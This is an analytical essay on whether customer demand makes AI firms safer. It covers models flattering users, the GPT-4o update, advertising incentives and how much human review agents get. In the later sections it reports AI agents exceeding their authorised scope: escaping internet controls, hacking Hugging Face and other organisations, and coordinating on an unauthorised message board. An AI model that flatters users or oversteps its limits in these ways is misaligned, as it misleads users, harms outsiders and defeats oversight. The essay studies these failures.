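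In January 2026 Grok caused an international outcry by making sexualised images of real people without their consent. That month Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks, and said he was not interested in models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In February xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes.

The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Ed Forst, the head of GSA, had warned the White House about Grok's safety. According to the newspaper, staff who examined the model thought it was too eager to please users and too easy to manipulate with faulty data. Those are reliability problems as well as safety problems, so even a buyer interested only in its own operations had reason to hesitate.

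At the Defense Department in early 2026, a supplier's willingness to allow all lawful uses seems to have mattered more than its safety record. The objections to Grok did not stop the purchases, and xAI had accepted the term that Anthropic refused. But the comparison does not show that the government prefers careless suppliers. It bought from several companies at once, and it may have used Grok only for tasks where its faults mattered little. The price agencies paid was also too low to show how much they valued the product.

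### What the penalty costs

Anthropic can afford to lose the government's business, which brings in less than 1% of the company's revenue. If the Defense Department had paid the full $200 million of its contract in a single year, the payment would have been about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. A provider with $400 million in annual sales would have found the same contract much harder to refuse.

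The designation may cost Anthropic more through its effect on other customers. Under some contracts, a defence contractor may have to find out where it uses Claude in government work, report it and stop if told to. Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 million a year on Claude, including $50,000 for defence projects. It could keep its defence work separate, but if the checks cost more than Claude is worth to it, it will drop Claude everywhere. Anthropic would then lose $1 million a year, although the rule covered only $50,000 of that spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that officials' opinion of the company could affect its commercial customers, and this is one way that could happen.

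Officials' priorities also change. The Biden administration required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to check it for discrimination. The 2025 memoranda kept the testing but dropped the separate steps against discrimination, and later guidance added ideological neutrality. GSA then removed most of the neutrality language from its clause within seven months, under the same president. Testing before use has survived these changes so far, so a supplier that invests in it can expect the next administration to value that work, but has much less reason to expect it to value limits on what officials may do with the supplier's models.

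## Are the incentives of consumer products worse?

Amodei favors selling to businesses partly because, he argues, companies that depend on consumers end up building products to hold people's attention. Consumer and business products differ in four ways that affect how much reason a provider has to be careful.

| | Consumer chatbot | Business product |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Subscribers and advertisers; many users pay nothing | The employer, not the employee who uses it |
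| What the provider measures | Ratings, preferences and return visits | Seats in use and tokens consumed |
| Who notices a failure | Often only the user, who may enjoy it | Colleagues, managers and the customer's own clients |
| How easily the user leaves | Within minutes, unless attached to the chatbot | Slowly, once the company has built work around it |

Consumer and enterprise products differ most in who notices a failure. A consumer whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may rate the answer highly and come back the next day. If an analyst brings the same plan to work, a manager who has to fund it may spot the problem. The manager can also be wrong, but is a second reader with a reason to care whether the plan works.

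Consumers can leave more easily, which should make providers more careful. But users leave over things they dislike, and most people like praise.

### How approval trains a model to flatter

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on people's preferences can make it worse:

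1. A model writes several answers to the same message, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Some people choose an answer because it agrees with them, even though it is wrong.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It learns to give agreement a higher score.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on these scores, so it agrees more often.

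The last step sometimes increases flattery. The paper proves that it does so when flattering answers are more common among the high-scoring answers than among all the answers the model would have written beforehand. Suppose a user makes a false claim and, before this step, the chatbot would agree in 30 of 100 answers and correct the user in 70. If six of the ten highest-scoring answers agree, training the chatbot to write more answers like those ten moves its agreement rate from 30% towards 60%. This can happen even if the average correction scores higher than the average agreement, because strong training favours the top answers.

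Choosing models by return visits can have the same effect, even if no one rates an answer. A company can try several versions of a model, count how many people come back the next day and release the version with the highest count. If flattery brings people back, the company will pick a flattering version without intending to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described the best-known case in two posts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

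OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

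*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on their choices by then. Early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, so users evidently liked something other than greater ability.

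*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company's engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

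The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says expert testers found the behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly report sycophancy. However, three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

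Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, but Altman acknowledged that this version was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

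OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

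### What flattery does to users

Experiments suggest that flattery can please users while harming them and other people. In the live-chat study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked with an AI model about a personal conflict. Those who got a sycophantic model rated its answers 0.38 points higher in quality than the comparison group did, and rated themselves 0.51 points more likely to return. They were also 1.06 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the conflict. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have recorded an improvement and missed the harm, some of which fell on the other person in the conflict. The study measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

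A longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI model, or to no model. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal problems, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so flattery probably does less harm in everyday use.

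*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models flattered users more when the context was emotional. It used posts from two Reddit forums, one where people ask whether they behaved badly and one for unpopular opinions. People probably confide in a consumer chatbot more often than in an accounting tool, though a manager asking a workplace chatbot how to deal with a colleague may be just as upset.

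Researchers disagree about what counts as flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that, among answers to requests for moral advice, those classed as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, a quality that helps people talk across disagreements. A provider that trained its model to score lower on sycophancy might therefore make it less receptive. This objection applies less when a model endorses a false claim or a dangerous plan.

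Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot caused or worsened the illness, but even a rare effect would matter with so many users.

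### Usage targets and advertising

OpenAI began closely tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial inside the company. OpenAI defends this by saying that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but the data doesn't show whether a user came back for help or for praise.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. But competition for users could also hold back advertising. In December Altman declared a "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans in order to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

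In January 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that advertisements would not influence answers, appear near topics such as health or politics, or be shown to users it believed were under 18. It also said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The New Republic reported that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at the company, resigned in February because she thought advertising might lead OpenAI to pursue engagement as social media companies had.

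OpenAI has since expanded its advertising business quickly. By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which is less than $1 a year per user. The research firm Sacra estimates OpenAI's total revenue at about $40 billion a year in July, so advertising made up only about 2.5% of it.

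Advertising's small share limits the pressure for now, but the incentive grows with use. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains that when a conversation suggests someone may want to buy something, one of OpenAI's models writes search queries, and the ad system finds suitable ads and holds an auction. OpenAI treats showing no ad as a normal result, but more conversations about things to buy still give it more chances to hold an auction, whether or not anyone at the company has a target for time spent.

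The separation between advertisements and answers may also be weakening. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reported that in November OpenAI removed a statement that its partnerships did not influence ChatGPT's product results. OpenAI still says those results are not advertisements, and the removal does not prove that partners now influence them. In December OpenAI gave all Plus subscribers "dots", an assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and can buy things with the user's approval. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reported that OpenAI has not ruled out advertising there. A paid recommendation could do more harm in such an assistant than beside a list of search results, because the user may never see the alternatives.

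### How consumers punish failures

Public complaints got the April update withdrawn within days, while business customers who objected to Anthropic's 30-day data rule waited 12 weeks for an exemption. Restoring an old model is simpler than redesigning a safeguard, but the comparison shows that consumers can act together quickly when they all see the same fault.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits and had begun searching conversations for discussions of self-harm and offering alerts for parents.

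Some users leave or cut back. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from people who had noticed ChatGPT's flattery. Some stopped chatting with it and used it only for practical tasks, and many thought OpenAI had made it flatter them to keep them engaged. These comments are weak evidence about users who did not notice the flattery.

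Consumers punish corrections too. Some found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman responded by promising friendlier personalities and erotic conversations for adults. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the model's remaining fans protested, though they made up only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people a day, according to Fortune (2026).

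### Whether business products avoid the problem

Business products also give providers a reason to encourage use. Metered customers pay for every token, and a company that buys 1,000 seats but finds only 400 in use will probably buy fewer next year. In a February 2026 message to staff, Altman said ChatGPT was growing by more than 10% a month and celebrated growth of about 50% in a week for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

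Workplace tools can also learn from feedback to flatter their users. tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026) describes a hypothetical programmer who gives a thumbs-down to an AI code reviewer for finding a real bug. If the tool's developer adjusts it to avoid such ratings, it will find fewer bugs and get better reviews. A business has some protection against this, because it bears the cost when a bug eventually breaks something and so has a reason to want bugs found. It loses much of that protection if it judges the tool only by its employees' ratings.

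The two markets also share models. Until February 2026, according to an item on Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI offered developers a model called chatgpt-4o-latest. A business could therefore build its own product on a version of GPT-4o made for ChatGPT. OpenAI's posts about the April update discuss only ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether the model offered to developers had the same fault.

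Selling to a business does not remove an AI provider's incentive to keep users attached if that business depends on their attachment. In 2020 the companion app Replika was a business customer of OpenAI and ran on one of its models. Many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots, and some became distraught when the app began to charge for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about eating disorders and suicide. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

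Safer behaviour can also spread from one market to another. In a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to dissuade the would-be attacker. People who use Claude for free benefit from that behaviour. But Anthropic's founders cared about safety before they had customers, so the result is weak evidence that demand from businesses led to it.

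A provider that earns its money from doing work for companies has less reason to train a model on what pleases people in the moment. Moving towards business customers therefore weakens one well-documented cause of harm, unless the provider also keeps a large consumer product. Sacra estimates that OpenAI now gets more than half its revenue from businesses, but 1.2 billion people still use ChatGPT each week. A model that has stopped flattering its users may also be no better at refusing to help a hacker, so business buyers would have to demand that separately.

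## Does business demand for autonomous agents cancel the effect?

Companies buy AI agents to save their employees' time, and having a person check an agent's work uses up some of that time. Suppose an agent does a task that used to take a clerk 15 minutes. If a colleague spends five minutes checking the result, the company saves ten minutes. Without the check it saves 15, so the same agent is worth 50% more. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to build agents that work without supervision, and that could undo whatever care business customers encourage.

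### How much work companies give to agents

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Agents may do only a narrow range of work, even at large companies, since only 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in IT, the most common function, and 10% in software engineering.

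Programmers have gone furthest in using autonomous agents. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened to human checks as AI did more of the programming, using data on 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). The average developer went from 21 pull requests per month before the announcement to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by 46%, with company-wide trends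 accounting for the rest of the increase.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

Over nine months, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, though its staff had only just started using the tool when that period began. Anthropic's income from this customer therefore grew while human review shrank. The company had no obvious reason to regret reviewing less, because the share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise. The reversal rate is a coarse measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and it would miss a security hole that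 nobody had found yet. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so most firms have probably changed less.

### How closely people check an agent's requests

A company can have a person approve every step and still get very little checking. Claude Code has traditionally asked its user for permission before taking many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming by itself. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read whole plans more carefully than single commands.

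Anthropic also tested how often people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a programmer at work might do better. Those conditions less easily explain the decline over a session, which matters because companies want agents to work in long sessions.

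Many users also reduce the number of approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps and let the agent run for longer, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise somebody competent. It works when the user is watching and the mistake is visible, but less well when an action does its damage before the user can interrupt.

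In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic says this program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers. The figure is Anthropic's own, published to justify a change that also lets customers use more of its product. If the figure is roughly right, customers' impatience with permission requests led to a better safeguard than the one it replaced. Auto mode remained optional for large companies at first, and in October Anthropic was still promising to email their administrators before it became the default.

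### When careful review pays

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day and an employee needs five minutes to check each one. At $60 an hour, checking them all costs $5,000 a day. Suppose also that one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong and causes $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000 a day. If the company bears all of that harm and careful checking prevents 80% of it, checking saves the company $8,000 a day, which is more than it costs.

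If the company bears only a fifth of the harm, the same checks save it $1,600 a day, for a net loss of $3,400. Society would still gain $3,000 a day. The company gains from checking everything only if it bears more than 62.5% of the harm.

It also has cheaper options. The table is based on the assumptions that a ten-second glance at every task prevents 13.6% of the harm, the same as the testers' success rate, and that the 100 riskiest tasks account for three-quarters of the expected harm.

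| Daily review | Cost | Harm prevented | Company's net gain if it bears all the harm | Company's net gain if it bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ten seconds on every task | $167 | $1,360 | $1,193 | $105 |
| Five minutes on every task | $5,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 | −$3,400 |
| Five minutes on the 100 riskiest tasks | $500 | $6,000 | $5,500 | $700 |

A company that bears only a fifth of the harm would rather check everything briefly than check everything properly. A contract or regulation that merely requires human approval could therefore result in many approvals that provide little protection.

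Checking only the riskiest tasks is the best option in both columns. It is also the best option for society, since checking the other 900 would cost $4,500 and prevent only $2,000 of harm. The conflict between autonomy and care is therefore much smaller for a company that knows which tasks are dangerous. A company with a new agent may not know, and it will probably first identify the tasks that could hurt the company itself.

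Better agents don't necessarily reduce total harm. Suppose the provider cuts serious failures to one task in 100,000. Expected harm falls to $1,000 a day, and the company can sensibly stop checking everything, which is one reason it would pay for the better agent. If it then gives the agent 20 times as many tasks, expected harm rises to $20,000 a day, twice the original amount. The company may be happy with that, especially if other people bear most of the harm.

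### What went wrong in 2026

The year's best-known agent failures happened in the providers' own tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations in July, then compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that no model it planned to release soon was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and that it had deactivated the prototype.

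OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three outside researchers later spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their independent account covers only part of what happened.

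OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its past cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. IT Pro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* reports that engineers had given the models internet access by mistake. As in OpenAI's case, the models lacked the safeguards that customers normally get. Anthropic said that its most recent model stopped pursuing the test's goal after identifying the environment as real.

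These incidents are weak evidence about customer demand, because no customer set the tasks or asked for the safeguards to be removed. They do show that capable agents can leave their authorised scope to reach a goal, a fault buyers care about. They also show that the damage can fall on outsiders, since Hugging Face and the three organisations had no part in setting up the tests.

Surveys cover failures in companies' own use of agents:

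- The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Of these, 31% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In Britain the share was 53%.
- IT Pro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs. About half had confirmed or suspected an unintended or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year.
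- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey of 202 business leaders by the research firm EMA. The headline figure is the share that had seen an agent go beyond its intended scope.

The lowest figure comes from the strictest question, which counted only failures that affected the business or its customers. Companies that sell software for managing or protecting AI systems paid for all three surveys, and they benefit if customers are worried. But even the lowest figure would mean these failures are common.

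Some of these incidents probably affected outsiders. In the Salt Labs survey, more than half of the respondents who reported an incident said that an agent had made an unauthorised call to an external system or an unauthorised transaction. More than four in ten said that an agent had changed or deleted data, which usually hurts the company that owns the agent.

### How customers reacted

The best evidence that companies became more cautious comes from two surveys of VentureBeat's readers, from July and August 2026, which Plumb (2026) compares in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The surveys asked whether companies would let agents change live systems based on automated tests, with no human review. Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes, or was preparing to allow it within a year, fell from 75% to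 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The timing fits a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, but other explanations are possible. Each survey drew a different group of volunteers, and the August one had only 140 respondents. More of them had the final say over AI purchases than in July, though the figure also fell among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%. Companies' own bad experiences may have mattered more than the news. Among those that tested their systems before launch, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The headline figure also combines permissions already granted with plans, so companies may have dropped plans without reducing the autonomy of agents already in use.

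Mascellino reports that companies in the EMA survey had paused or ended 30% of their agent pilots, and that security was a major factor in nearly half of the stalled projects. These figures support the claim that buyers won't delegate to agents they don't trust, but they don't show that the July incidents influenced those decisions.

Many companies were already cautious before July. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) cites a survey of 500 large companies from earlier in the year by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Nearly 60% said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS Research concluded that companies' limited ability to contain agents restricted their use more than the agents' own shortcomings did.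 If so, a provider whose agents reliably stayed within their limits could sell much more work to the same customers.

However, customers may respond by containing agents themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told companies to identify their riskiest agents, remove unnecessary permissions and make sure they could shut agents down, according to TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warned companies against relying on providers' safeguards, which he considered less binding than access controls.

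This is good advice for a customer, but it weakens the pressure on the provider, as in Tsoy's model. The August answers to VentureBeat fit that pattern. When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review and 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems. Only 11% chose safety and policy tests, which include checking whether an agent refuses when it should.

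Customers' precautions still give outsiders some protection. An agent without internet access cannot break into another company's systems, whatever its owner's reason for cutting it off. Some buyers may also choose weaker models. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering company QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most companies should use cheaper, less capable agents for now. If many companies did so, providers would earn less from their most powerful models, which carry the most severe risks.

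The incidents did not stop large customers from expanding their use of AI. In September, Amodei joined Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's annual conference to discuss the launch of Claudeforce. Kelly (2026) reports in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* that most of their conversation was about the pace and dangers of AI development. Salesforce is also an investor in Anthropic, which gave it an extra reason to keep expanding its use of AI.

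### When autonomy and care go together

Demand for autonomy and demand for reliability go together when an agent that misbehaves would hurt the company using it. A company will not let an agent run its payroll unsupervised if the agent might pay the wrong people, so the provider has to make the agent dependable before it can sell the autonomy. Tinkoff and colleagues found a matching pattern among the 6% of respondents who reported the largest financial gains from AI. In most business functions, these companies were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. They were also much more likely to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions. However, the group had only 92 members, and these companies may do more of both simply because they are well run.

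However, many companies evidently delegate to agents before working out how to control them. In the Salt Labs survey, 86% of organisations used at least one agent, but only 17.5% could automatically stop one that misbehaved, and 12.5% could consistently trace everything their agents had done. Until companies have these controls, a provider can sell them autonomy without having earned much trust.

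The demands conflict when an agent helps its owner by exceeding its authority on someone else's system. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent gets past a login page to find them. The retailer receives an accurate list and may never learn how the agent got it. An agent that stopped to ask would have seemed slower and less capable. Permissions don't solve this if the retailer has given the agent free use of the web.

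Demand for autonomous agents also conflicts with safety over severe risks. Software companies pay for agents that can work for hours without help, and the same ability would help a criminal carry out a long attack or let a runaway model act before anyone noticed. Honest customers can keep their own agents away from sensitive systems, but they cannot restrict what criminals do with the same model or what happens during the provider's tests.

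## Have customers changed what AI firms do about severe risks?

Customers are a plausible cause of a company's decision if they asked for it beforehand and no other cause explains it equally well. Anthropic's new data retention design passes this test because banks and other customers objected to the old rule, helped design a replacement, and then got it. The test can miss some influence, since customers may complain in private and companies may act in anticipation of complaints. But without such a test, it would be easy to credit customers with every precaution a company takes.

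The table applies the test to the main decisions of 2026 that bear on severe risks.

| Decision | Reason given or reported | Other likely causes | Any public sign that customers asked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | Pausing alone could leave less careful rivals in front | Competition | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (August and September) | Their agents had got past controls | Possible lawsuits and regulation | Not for a pause, though many wanted better-controlled agents |
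| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | It did not reliably keep to its authorised scope | Earlier incidents, possible lawsuits and regulation | Not for this decision, but they wanted agents that keep to their limits |
| Anthropic and OpenAI commit to embedded outside evaluators (September) | Outsiders should be able to check what the companies do | Incidents, employees, politics | No |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | It wanted better security and alignment first | Protecting its own property, its leaders' beliefs | No |

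### A weaker pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Until February 2026, the policy included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 kept the pledge only for times when Anthropic has a clear lead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, this could lead to "a world that is less safe". According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan also pointed to competitors when he explained the change to TIME.

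Demand for safety cannot explain a decision to weaken a safety commitment, and there is no public sign that customers resisted the loss of the pledge as strongly as they fought the 30-day data rule. The data rule affected their own contracts, whereas the pledge protected them only in the way it protected everyone else.

In June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. To Vima reports that the company proposed a global agreement and a way to verify that competitors complied. Anthropic would pause only if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Customers could meet that condition only by persuading every leading provider to slow down at once.

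### Pauses after the summer's incidents

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September OpenAI went further and paused training of its most capable models and other work in which those models used tools.

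News agencies disagreed about what prompted the September pause. Press Trust of India pointed to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got round OpenAI's internet controls. The Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to what its own agents had done. Some customers had become warier of agents by August, but the same incidents could have alarmed OpenAI and its customers separately. Their reactions therefore do not show that either influenced the other.

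The case for customers' influence is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October public release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Business customers care a great deal about that fault.

But no customer has publicly said it asked OpenAI to hold the model back. OpenAI had just been through two months of embarrassing incidents, and lawmakers were proposing to make developers liable when their agents hack someone. Customers may have contributed to the decision, but these pressures could also explain it without them. It would help to know whether OpenAI's sales staff argued for or against the release.

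### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei disclosed in an essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei pitched the essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

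*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is accurate, then Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's pauses, which are best explained by incidents.

He did not say that customers had asked for it either. Theft of the weights is a severe risk because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for anything. The weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have good reason to guard them even if its customers did not care and it did not fear a catastrophe.

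Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%. At the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, losing six weeks of that increase would cost nearly $800 million. The 10% is invented, and the real effect could be larger. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, although without them customers would have spent some of that money on older Claude models.

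Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and because Anthropic kept releasing models that customers could buy, including one ten days before the share sale. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its S-1, as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that the company rescheduled something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

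Other decisions may have set Anthropic back more. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Customers probably didn't cause the delay, because they would normally want a better model sooner.

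### Evaluators, employees and rivals

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check its work. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. METR had already been embedded at Anthropic since 12 August.

METR stayed until 29 October. It reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding matters to anyone who fears that AI development will outrun its safeguards, but an insurer choosing a model to read claims would have little use for it. Business customers are therefore unlikely to have pushed for the visit.

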